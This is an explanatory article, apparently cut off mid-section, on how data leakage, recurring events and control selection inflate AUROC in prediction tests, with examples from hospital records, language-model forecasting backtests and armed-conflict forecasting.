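# How leakage and the choice of controls inflate predictive accuracy, and what truncating data before the event does about it

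## How a prediction is tested, and how the test can be too easy

Predictive modelling uses past records to estimate whether an event will happen to a particular unit, such as a patient, a country or one run of a computer program. The event, also called the outcome, may be a diagnosis, a civil war or a crash. The model's inputs are called *features*, and they may include age, blood pressure, last year's economic growth or the number of hospital visits in the past six months. The model turns these into a score, and a higher score means that the event is more likely.

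Waiting for future outcomes can take years, so developers test new models on past data. They collect units whose outcomes they already know, some that had the event (*cases*) and some that did not (*controls*), and divide them into two sets. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its scores match the known outcomes in the *training set* as closely as possible. The developers then run the model on the *test set*, which played no part in the fitting, and compare its scores with the known outcomes.

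The test set stands in for the future, and it does this well only if its units, and the information about each of them, resemble those the model will be used on. Whoever builds the test set makes many small decisions that affect this resemblance, and can easily make the task simpler than the real one without noticing.

### The timeline of one prediction

Suppose a woman's medical record begins in 2010, and on 1 March 2018 a model scores her risk of getting a cancer diagnosis within a year. That day is the *prediction date* (papers also call it the index date or time zero). The features may use only what her doctors entered up to then. The year that follows, to 1 March 2019, is the *horizon*. She is diagnosed on 1 September 2018, inside the horizon, so she is a case. If she had been diagnosed in June 2019, she would have counted as a control. The six months between the end of the usable record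 and her diagnosis are the *gap*.

Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) use different terms for the same timeline in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, a study of hospital models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They call the stretch of record that supplies the features the "observation window" and the horizon the "prediction window". They also allow a "lead window", a delay between the prediction date and the start of the prediction window, which in effect sets a minimum for the gap. A model might have to forecast sepsis 8 to 12 hours ahead and get no credit for cases that begin sooner. In a hospital the model may run every hour, so that a single admission yields dozens of these timelines.

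The result of a test depends a good deal on how the researchers pick the prediction date. In a *cohort test*, they start from a moment that anyone could identify at the time, such as admission to hospital, and look forward. In an *event-anchored test*, they start from the event and count back, say to 12 hours before the onset of sepsis. Lauritsen and colleagues found that most published sepsis models use the second design, which they call right alignment. When a model is in use, nobody can pick the prediction date this way, because the onset has not happened yet. Controls never have an onset, so researchers have to make one up for them. Some draw a random time during the stay, and others take the last entry in the record.

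### AUROC as a ranking probability

The result of such a test is usually a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Every unit that scores above a chosen threshold is flagged. The share of cases flagged is the *true positive rate*, and the share of controls flagged is the *false positive rate*. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest.

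Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area is also the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. If the threshold is set at one control's score, the true positive rate is the share of cases that score higher than that control. The area under the curve is the average of that share over all controls, which is the probability that a random case outranks a random control. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives the same argument using integrals.

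The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can be computed by hand by comparing every case with every control. Each pair gets 1 point if the case has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 if the control has the higher score, and the AUC is the average over all pairs. For example, if two cases have scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three controls have scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the six pairs get 4.5 points in total, so the AUC is 0.75.

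| | Control 0.6 | Control 0.4 | Control 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The points add up to 4.5 over six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Real tests use the same calculation with more pairs. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 CT images on a five-point scale. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal images formed 2,958 pairs, and the points totaled 2,642, for an AUROC of 0.893.

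The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. The *base rate*, the share of the population that has the event within the horizon, doesn't affect it either. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* notes that guessing earns 50% in forecasts of war, even when peace is far more common. This makes the AUROC convenient for comparing studies, but it doesn't show how many alarms will be false. It does depend heavily on which controls are in the table.

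Some predictors give only a yes or a no: the patient takes a certain drug or does not. There is then a shortcut:

AUROC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the AUROC of a yes-or-no predictor as the average of the true positive rate, T, and the share of controls left unflagged, 1 − F, where F is the false positive rate. A case ranks above a control when the case has a yes and the control a no, which happens with probability T(1 − F). They tie when both have a yes or both a no, with probability TF + (1 − T)(1 − F). Adding half the probability of a tie to the first probability gives (1 + T − F)/2, which equals that average. In Muschelli's worked table, the predictor flags 50 of 85 positives and 32 of 84 negatives, so T is 0.588, F is 0.381 and the AUROC is 0.604.

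Counting ties as half matters a lot when there are only two possible scores. Without the half points, the same table gives 0.364, which looks worse than guessing. Muschelli found that two commands in the statistics package Stata return these two different answers for the same data, though nearly all other software counts ties as half. Muschelli also objects more broadly that a yes/no predictor has only one pair of rates, so the straight lines that software draws through that point show trade-offs the predictor cannot provide. The shortcut is still useful for judging whether a single feature carries a suspicious amount of information.

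### Leakage

In 2008 a data-mining contest asked entrants to find hospital records with a diagnosis of pneumonia caught in hospital. To hide the answer, the organisers replaced the pneumonia code, which could appear in any of four diagnosis columns, with "-1" and shifted the remaining diagnoses left to fill the gaps. The blog post *Columbia Data Science course, week 12* (mathbabe, 2012) reports a lecture in which Claudia Perlich, a member of the winning team, explained that a row containing only -1s must have held pneumonia and nothing else, while a row with no -1 almost certainly never held it.

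Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, estimated that this trace alone would give an AUROC of 0.84. The contest's runner-up scored 0.83. The team's winning entry included the trace as a feature and reached 0.88, as did a version without it. They concluded that their automatic method of building features had probably captured the trace anyway, so such an artefact can improve a model's score without the modeller noticing it. In a breast-cancer contest the same year, the same team found that patient ID numbers predicted the disease. Of the patients with IDs below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with 1% to 2% in the higher ranges, probably because the organisers had pooled data from several sources.

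Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich gave the general treatment of leakage in *Leakage in data mining* (2011), and published a longer journal version with Ori Stitelman the next year. In the longer version, they define leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends on the model's purpose, so they ask modellers to state that purpose explicitly first. They also recommend strictly separating the data used for learning from the data used for prediction.

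Leakage is just as much a problem in published science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the features and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. This relationship is absent from the population the scientific claim is about, so the test usually overstates the model's performance. In practice, leakage is any information available to the model in the test but not in the use the claim is about.

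They sort leakage into three families with eight types in all:

- *Unclean separation of training and test data.* At the crudest, there is no test set and the researchers score the model on the data they fitted it to. More often the separation fails in a side step. They fill in missing values using both sets at once, choose the most predictive features by looking at all the data, or leave duplicates of one record on both sides of the split.
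- *Illegitimate features.* One study used a patient's blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. Someone who takes the drugs already has the diagnosis, and a new patient has no such entry. Kapoor and Narayanan give no sub-types here, because deciding which features are legitimate takes knowledge of the field.
- *A test set not drawn from the population of interest.* The test data may be older than the training data, or the same patients may appear in both when the claim concerns new patients. Or the sample may be skewed: a study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

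Earlier work did not count skewed sampling as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan do because, like other leakage, it inflates reported accuracy through a spurious correlation between features and outcome. Under the narrower definition it can be called sampling bias, but the reported accuracy is inflated by the same amount.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. They regard this count as a lower bound because fields describe these mistakes in different words, which makes a systematic search hard, and because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. By May 2024, the list on their project site, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Their article also re-analyses forecasts of civil war and proposes a questionnaire, the model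 info sheet, for catching leakage.

These totals show that the problem is widespread, but not what share of all scientific papers have it, because the reviewed papers were not a random sample. The share varies widely between reviews. One found pitfalls in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, and another found them in 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal decisions. Counting papers also doesn't show how much each error added to the reported accuracy. Measuring that requires running the same test with and without the error.

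### Three errors that survive a clean split

Most textbook advice is about keeping training and test data separate. Separating them can fail to expose the errors that matter most for forecasting events, because those errors are present in both sets.

The most common candidate is a *precursor*, a sign, action or record entry that appears because the event is approaching. For example, a doctor who suspects cancer orders a scan, and the order enters the record, correctly dated, some weeks before the diagnosis. If 70% of cases and 4% of controls have such an order, the shortcut above gives that feature alone an AUROC of (1 + 0.70 − 0.04)/2 = 0.83, which mostly reflects the doctor's suspicion. Whether this is leakage depends on the use. A radiology department can legitimately use the order to decide whose scan to read first, but it can't support a claim to find cancer before any doctor suspects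 it. The usual remedy is *truncation*, which means deleting everything in each record after a cut-off set some time before the event.

A test can also be too easy because many events recur. A patient treated for depression in 2015 is more likely than others to have the diagnosis entered again in 2018, and a country at war last year is quite likely to be at war this year. If the test counts the repeat entry as a new event, a *history-only baseline*, which checks only whether the unit has had the event before, may score very well. Checking dates will not remove the earlier instance, because it was known on the prediction date. It is a fair input when the claim is about relapse, but a test of a claim about first onset should exclude repeat events.

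The choice of controls can also raise the AUROC, even with the same model and the same cases. In the table of two cases and three controls, the control that scored 0.6 could be replaced with one that scores 0.05, such as a healthy twenty-year-old in a test of cancer prediction. The second case would then score higher than that control instead of lower, which would raise the points from 4.5 to 5.5 out of six and the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92.

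## Checking that every input was known at the time of prediction

Developers check the inputs before choosing controls, because no choice of controls can correct a test whose inputs already contain the answer. They set the prediction date, list every input the model receives, and find out when each one entered the system the model would read from in use. The last step takes most of the work, because an entry can reach the system hours, days or months after its recorded date.

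### Event time and storage time

A hospital record often has more than one time for the same fact. The *event time* is when it happened to the patient, and the *storage time* is when the database received it. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 9:00 on Monday and the laboratory reports bacteria in it at 15:00 on Tuesday. If a developer sorts the record by event time and tests a model as of Monday evening, the model gets a result that doctors didn't have until Tuesday afternoon.

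*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the recorded time of an event can differ from when it happened. A single laboratory test can have five times: the order, the planned collection, the actual collection, the preliminary result and the validated result. Nurses often write up their rounds afterwards, so an entry made at 10:13 may describe a wound check at about 8:20. Some software records the scheduled time instead, so a task scheduled for 8:00, done at 9:12 and entered at 11:31 appears as 8:00. Many entries exactly on the hour are a warning sign of this. Other fields keep only the time of the latest edit, and the earlier value is lost.

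Their rule is to use storage time for inputs and event time for outcomes. Using event time for outcomes matters as much as using storage time for inputs. If a blood sample taken at 9:00 shows kidney injury and the result arrives at noon, a developer who dates the onset at noon counts three hours of existing injury as time before the event, and a model that flags the injury at 11:00 can be counted as having predicted it. Most diagnosis codes have no recorded time, so the cautious choice is to treat them as arriving at the end of the admission.

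Albu and colleagues also describe a test that catches mistakes in the code. The developers run the data from a finished admission through their pipeline once in full, then again in steps, giving it only what had arrived by each prediction time. If the features differ between the two runs, data from later in the stay has got into the earlier features. Later information can also affect which patients are included. A developer who picks out heart patients by their discharge codes, or leaves out patients who later died, is choosing the sample using information that wasn't available at the time of prediction.

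### Billing codes finalised after discharge

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how high a model's score can be when researchers ignore storage time. The study used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. The outcome was death in hospital, which occurred in 8,417 admissions (2.0%). The only inputs were codes from the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), with no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. Hospitals use these codes for billing and finalise them after the patient has left.

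Three standard algorithms reached AUROCs of 0.976 (logistic regression), 0.973 (XGBoost) and 0.971 (random forest). Published models that used many more kinds of input from the same database had scored lower. The researchers separated the training and test data properly, dividing admissions by date and removing from the test set anyone who also had an admission in the training set, but both sets contained the late codes.

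The codes that most influenced the logistic regression show why it performed so well. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of death rise when a code is present and the other codes stay the same. Cardiac arrest had an odds ratio of 220, brain death 113 and an encounter for palliative care 98. Some of these estimates are rough (the 95% interval for brain death runs from 13 to 948), but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values. A patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain has only that code on the first day. The codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest come later, so a model given all of them at once uses information that wasn't known when the patient arrived.

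The XGBoost model also gave some weight to the code for a superficial injury of the cornea. The researchers suspect that staff document minor complaints when a patient is doing well, so the code indicates low risk. A reviewer who removed only the codes for obviously fatal conditions would leave this one in.

Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with those cited most per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs, even though the documentation of both databases warns against this. The researchers suspect that studies of private hospital data do this at least as often, but they could not check.

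The researchers did not train a comparison model on only the codes that doctors would have known at admission, so the study does not show how much too high 0.97 is. Some codes, such as diabetes, carry over from earlier visits and are real information about risk. Hospitals add a "present on admission" flag to codes, but coders assign it after coding, so it has the same storage time as the rest. The researchers advise using storage time alone, or codes from earlier admissions if nobody has since revised them in a dispute with an insurer. They also want each article to state briefly where every class of variable came from and when it became available.

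### Drugs, length of stay and defining laboratory values

A storage-time check can miss Kapoor and Narayanan's example of an illegitimate feature, the use of blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticised a model that predicted new hypertension within the following year with an AUROC of 0.870. Five of its six most important inputs were common drugs for hypertension, including lisinopril and amlodipine. The prescriptions may well have been in the system on the prediction date, but some patients already had hypertension that nobody had yet coded. The outcome was therefore dated by its storage time when it should have been dated by its event time.

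The critics asked for a corrected figure but could not supply one. They measured the effect of a similar error in a model, built on other data, that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. One of its inputs was mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after a patient has entered. Removing that input lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision, the share of flagged patients who did enter intensive care, from 0.49 to 0.17. The critics add that no statistical method can detect leakage by itself, and that someone has to know how each input is produced.

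Length of stay is easier to miss, since it can appear in a table next to age and sex. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, found this error in their own earlier work. Their earlier model predicted, 48 hours into an intensive-care stay, whether the patient would die in hospital. Its inputs included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves, and patients with longer stays died more often. They removed it, along with the diagnosis codes, and reported AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.900 for the new version across test periods. They also changed how the model represents each measurement, so the difference between the two versions does not isolate the effect of the leak.

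Some models that predict chronic kidney disease use the same laboratory values that doctors use to diagnose it: serum creatinine, the filtration rate estimated from it, and albumin in the urine. If those values come from the day the label was assigned, the model only has to relearn the diagnostic rule. Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, scored 19 studies for such inputs and close proxies for them. The 14 studies with high leakage scores reported a mean accuracy of 95.48%, compared with 80.16% for the five with low scores.

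They attribute the 15-point gap to leakage, but some of it probably has another cause. Eight of the 14 high-leakage studies used the same public dataset of 400 patients, and none of the five studies outside that group did. The review's own experiment avoids this problem by training four models with and without the defining values. Every model reached an AUROC of 1.00 with those values and between 0.985 and 0.994 without them, so this dataset left very little room for inflation.

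The review also counts the values that define the outcome as leakage wherever they appear, including in at least two studies that measured them before the outcome. That seems too strict. Creatinine measured on the day of diagnosis is part of the diagnosis, but a value from a year earlier is a reasonable predictor of who will develop kidney disease.

### Who uses the prediction, and how often

Davis and colleagues argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) that banning data from the future, which modellers call the "no time machine" rule, is not enough. They recommend also considering the cadence of the predictions, the perspective behind them, and their applicability.

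Whether a model can use an input depends partly on how often the model runs. A model that runs once, at admission, cannot use a potassium result from the sixth hour, but one that runs every hour can use it from then on. An input's usefulness also depends on who reads the score. An input that reflects a doctor's own suspicion, such as the scan order before a cancer diagnosis, gives that doctor no new information, but a central team watching several hundred beds might still learn something from it.

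Applicability concerns whether the prediction still matters for the patient. Albu and colleagues give the example of a family that has decided to withdraw care from a dying patient. A model that predicts death as staff disconnect the ventilator will be correct but useless. They suggest predicting an earlier outcome instead, such as the first contact with palliative care.

The same reasoning can also show that an input is acceptable. The billing codes that spoil a forecast of death in hospital would be legitimate inputs to a model that runs a few months after discharge and estimates next year's costs. This is why Kaufman and colleagues ask modellers to state the model's purpose first.

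### A language model as an input with its own date

A large language model learns from text that stops at some date, the *training cutoff*. In a test on past events, the model is itself an input, and the cutoff acts as its storage time. If the training text runs past the event, the model may reproduce the result from that text instead of forecasting it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for *backtests*, in which researchers ask a model to forecast, as of some past date, events that have since happened.

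Most of these tests use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Leakage from training data can inflate accuracy substantially. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on questions about past events without any search tool. The model got 69.2% right overall, but 52.7% when questions that had opened before its August 2025 training cutoff were removed, though the remaining questions may also have been harder. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by giving two models the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of that year, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, with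 a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that came after both cutoffs, they scored 0.23 and 0.21, so DeepSeek was not simply the better forecaster.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date removes only part of the leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested nine models on 477 questions, instructing them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in performance between questions whose answers the models could remember and questions whose answers they could not. It worked worst for politics and geopolitics, where it closed only 33%. Reading a model's written reasoning does little to reveal the remaining leakage. Models trained to reason at length referred to later events in barely 1% of their answers, yet their remaining gap was larger than that of the other models, 0.097 against 0.067.

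Researchers therefore need a reliable cutoff date, but the ones developers state are only rough. They may cover the main training run but not later rounds that use newer data. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, could describe a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents when a prompt told it that its cutoff was November. They concede that the model might have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. A model's release date is a firm upper limit on its true cutoff, provided nobody updates the model or its standing instructions afterwards.

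Stated cutoffs can also be too late. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched the training text of OLMo-2, a model whose training data researchers can inspect, for documents from the committee that sets American interest rates. The latest was dated 2 November 2022, a year before the model's documented cutoff. A test of central-bank forecasts that used the stated cutoff would discard a year of usable questions.

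### Why a before-and-after comparison does not settle the matter

The usual check for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, proved that this comparison cannot measure leakage. They write the measured loss before the cutoff as

m = m₀ − L

where m₀ is the loss the model would have from legitimate knowledge alone and L is the reduction due to leakage. A backtest reveals only m, and any m₀ between m and 1 fits the data equally well. If the measured Brier score is 0.15, leakage could account for anything from 0 to 0.85, and adding questions does not narrow that range.

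The comparison can also suggest leakage where there is none. A model legitimately has more information about the period close to its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse for later questions even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, where leakage was impossible. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061.

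Even a partial memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's score. Suppose leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The error is multiplied by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)², so the Brier score falls by a fraction w(2 − w). For example, a forecast of 0.4 made without leakage for an event that happened scores 0.36. Moving it halfway to the outcome gives a forecast of 0.7 and a score of 0.09, so the score improves by three quarters as much as it would with full leakage.

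To check their reasoning, Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of it further on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments), which included news-style documents about forecasting questions, except that they removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copy trained on the outcomes had no advantage on questions without documents, an advantage of about 0.01 with one document per question, and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest.

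Measuring leakage in a real model requires an outside reference. One is the cutoff, because a model's legitimate knowledge should fade smoothly across that date while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. Another is a second model known to have no leakage for the period. Zhang and Stadie used forecasts that two related models had made in real time and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. A comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller jump of 0.034, which was not significant. Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump at the cutoffs of the other leading models they tested, although those tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

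*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), however, gave 3,000 resolved prediction-market questions to six models without search and found that the four Claude models' scores before and after the cutoff differed by only about 0.03. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the paper counts every question that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as "after", although it lists later cutoffs for three of the four models. Claude Opus 4.1, whose cutoff was March 2025, scored 0.211 before and 0.183 after. That is the opposite of what wholesale memorisation would produce, though by Zhang and Stadie's argument it does not show that the earlier scores were free of leakage. The paper did find signs of memory for widely traded events, which were no harder to predict than obscure ones before the cutoff but were harder after it.

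The fact that a question has already been resolved can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, a question someone might have posed in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has been resolved by 2025, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early like this. Researchers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

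### Search tools that return later pages

Many forecasting systems also search the web, which makes each page they read an input with its own storage time. Researchers usually set the search engine's date filter to the prediction date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited this filtering on about 390 resolved questions and more than 70,000 pages. With the filter on, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the prediction date for 71% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 81%. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

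They found four routes by which this happens:

- Site owners update a page and its original date stays. A missile-tracking page first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- A sidebar shows current headlines next to an old article.
- The page carries a wrong date. One, marked as last updated in 2020, mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A gap gives the answer away, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and contains no war.

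On 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer, a model given only clean pages scored 0.242, no better than without any search. Its score improved to 0.108 when it was given the pages with major leaks. This is close to a worst case because the sample included only questions whose answers had leaked. The same model also made the forecasts and judged which pages leaked.

Better filters reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. *OracleProto* (2026) added a filter that examines the content of each search result, but an audit of 10,000 results that had passed it found 137 that still stated a fact from after the prediction date. If such leaks fell at random, a forecast using 50 results would include at least one about half the time, though they probably cluster on certain questions. Even when content is filtered, the ranking of results can reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched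 for "wuhan" with the date restricted to before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

The alternative is to save the search results while the question is still open. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) queried four commercial search services every two days about unresolved prediction-market questions and stored the results. After the questions settled, it reran the same queries for 60 of the questions and had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from the new, date-filtered results. The middle columns of the table give the share of questions for which the results essentially stated the outcome.

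| Search results | Outcome revealed, no filter | Outcome revealed, date filter | Brier score, date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while open | 10% | not needed | 0.224 |
| Tavily, rerun | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, rerun | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, rerun | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% for the saved results consists mostly of facts already public and mistakes by the judging model. Exa's filter dropped every result it dated too late, but it let through the 61% that had no date. As a forecast, the market price scored 0.176 across the full question set, better than every model that worked from the saved results. A developer who relied on the Tavily or Exa filter would have reported a model that beat the market.

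Saved search results cover only the queries that were run, so a developer who wants to try different ones has to collect results again on new questions. Saving results also doesn't control what a model learned in training, so Tao and colleagues evaluate each model only on questions that opened after its release.

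## Handling earlier instances of the same outcome

A test can be too easy even when its inputs pass every check, because a unit's past events are often its most informative input. A model that uses them can score well without being able to predict a first event, although this is not the kind of leakage Kapoor and Narayanan found in civil war forecasts.

Past events predict later ones partly because they identify units that are always at higher risk. An event can also raise the risk of another. Civil wars often restart soon after they end, a pattern researchers call the conflict trap. In medical records, the "next event" may only be another record of the old one, because doctors enter a chronic disease again at visit after visit.

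### What history alone can score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 units. Of the 100 that had the event before, 60 have it again within the horizon. Of the other 900, 20 have it for the first time.

| | Event within the horizon | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the event before | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Never had it | 20 | 880 | 900 |

The history-only baseline flags the 100 units with a past event and no others. It catches 60 of the 80 cases, a true positive rate of 0.75, and wrongly flags 40 of the 920 controls, a false positive rate of 0.043. Because its predictions are yes-or-no, its AUROC is (1 + 0.75 − 0.043)/2 = 0.85. But among the 900 units with no past event, it misses all 20 first events. It gives all 900 the same score, so every case-control pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

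The 80 cases and 920 controls form 73,600 pairs. In 52,800 of them (72%), the case has had the event before and the control never has, and the baseline ranks all of these correctly. Only 17,600 pairs (24%) compare a case with no earlier event to a control with no earlier event. If a better model raised the AUROC among the 900 units with no earlier event from 0.5 to 0.7 and changed nothing else, the overall AUROC would rise only from 0.85 to 0.90.

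The overall figure also doesn't show where a gain came from. A model could reach 0.87 by ranking the 100 units with a past event perfectly and the other 900 no better than chance. Another could reach 0.87 by improving to 0.57 among the 900 while ranking the 100 no better than chance, and only this second model has any ability to predict a first event.

### War in countries without recent violence

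Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured this effect in forecasts of armed conflict for more than 190 countries. They counted a country as in conflict in any month with at least one death from armed violence, including terror attacks. They tried to predict *onsets*, the months when conflict breaks out after a peaceful month, and left out the later months of a continuing conflict, which are easier to predict.

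Most conflict onsets in Mueller and Rauh's data were relapses, with almost 90% of the 2,112 onsets coming within two years of the previous conflict. The risk of an onset in the next month was close to 40% just after a conflict ended, about 0.5% after two years, and about 0.2% after ten. Mueller and Rauh call predicting an outbreak in a country with no recent violence the "hard problem", and count an onset as hard if the country had gone at least ten years without a death from such violence.

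They gave their model two kinds of input, history and news. The history was three numbers: the months since the last death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500. For the news, they used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to reduce more than four million articles to the share of coverage on each of 30 topics, such as terrorism or trade. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated the risk for the next month from these inputs. For each month from February 2005 to August 2020, they retrained both the topic model and the random forest on the data up to the month before, then made the forecast.

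| Inputs | AUROC, all onsets | AUROC, hard onsets |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The two columns score the same forecasts from the same models. Across all onsets, adding four million news articles to three measures of past deaths did not improve accuracy. On hard onsets, the measures of past deaths did no better than chance (95% interval 0.44 to 0.63), and all of the combined model's accuracy came from the news. Hard onsets are rare, so the figures for them are less certain, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.86 for the combined model.

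AUROC on all onsets and AUROC on hard onsets can move in opposite directions. When Mueller and Rauh lengthened the horizon from a month to a year, the combined model's AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.96 on all onsets but fell from 0.79 to 0.71 on hard ones. A reader who saw only the overall figures would conclude that outbreaks are easier to predict over a year than over a month.

The effect of adding the history also depends on the algorithm. In a logistic regression that used the news, it raised overall AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 but lowered AUROC on hard onsets from 0.74 to 0.64. In a neural network, AUROC on hard onsets fell from 0.75 to 0.54. It did not fall in the random forest, probably because the trees can first split countries by their history and then use the news to distinguish among the peaceful ones. A developer who chose inputs by overall AUROC would have added the history in all three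 cases, making two of the models worse at predicting hard onsets.

The definition of the event also determines what counts as a first one. Mueller and Rauh repeated the test with the event defined as a month with at least 50 deaths. The model based on a country's history now scored 0.83 on hard cases, because a country with smaller numbers of deaths in the previous ten years could still count as hard, and the model also received the latest death count. This is useful for predicting that a small conflict will grow, but it isn't a forecast of violence in a peaceful country.

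### Persistent hot spots in Colombia and Indonesia

In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019) tried to predict violence within Colombia and Indonesia. They chose these countries because both have unusually detailed local data, so a failure there would suggest that early warning is even harder elsewhere. They used more than 350 predictors for Colombia's municipalities and more than 400 for Indonesia's subdistricts, including local violence, terrain, religion, crop prices, weather and elections. They trained several algorithms on earlier years, combined them, and forecast the next year.

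The combined model was very good at finding places that would have at least five violent incidents in the year. The table shows its AUROC for this outcome with different sets of inputs.

| Inputs | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.935 | 0.916 |
| Detailed record of past violence | 0.929 | 0.905 |
| All except past violence | 0.912 | 0.878 |
| Only inputs that never change in the data | 0.920 | 0.875 |
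| Last year's outcome | 0.808 | 0.748 |

Past violence alone predicted almost as well as all the features together. Leaving it out reduced accuracy only slightly, because terrain, remoteness and the structure of the local economy identify much the same places. So removing past events from the inputs does not test how well a model predicts first events. Other features can still reveal which units have had the event before, and those units remain in the test set.

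Blattman and colleagues also tried to predict escalation, which they defined as a rise of at least one standard deviation in the number of incidents from the year before (about 4.7 incidents in Indonesia and 3.4 in Colombia). Their models mostly identified places where violence often rises sharply, not when it would rise. The AUROCs were 0.841 in Indonesia and 0.798 in Colombia, but models using only inputs that never change reached 0.840 and 0.768, and such inputs can't explain why violence rises in one year and not another. The models did especially poorly at predicting how far each place would depart from its own average.

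The authors conclude that the models reliably identify persistent hot spots but fall short of a workable early-warning system. They still think identifying hot spots is useful, since a government with few police or peacekeepers needs to know where to send them. They also suggest that longer records or more frequent data, such as phone or media data, might help predict timing. Mueller and Rauh's results with news data give this some support, although those results concern whole countries and a different outcome.

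### First and repeat diagnoses

Models that predict the diagnoses a patient will receive at the next visit face the same problem, often in a stronger form. *EviCare* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models on hospital records from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. The researchers measured the precision of each model's top ten predictions twice, once on all diagnoses and once only on those that had not appeared in the patient's history.

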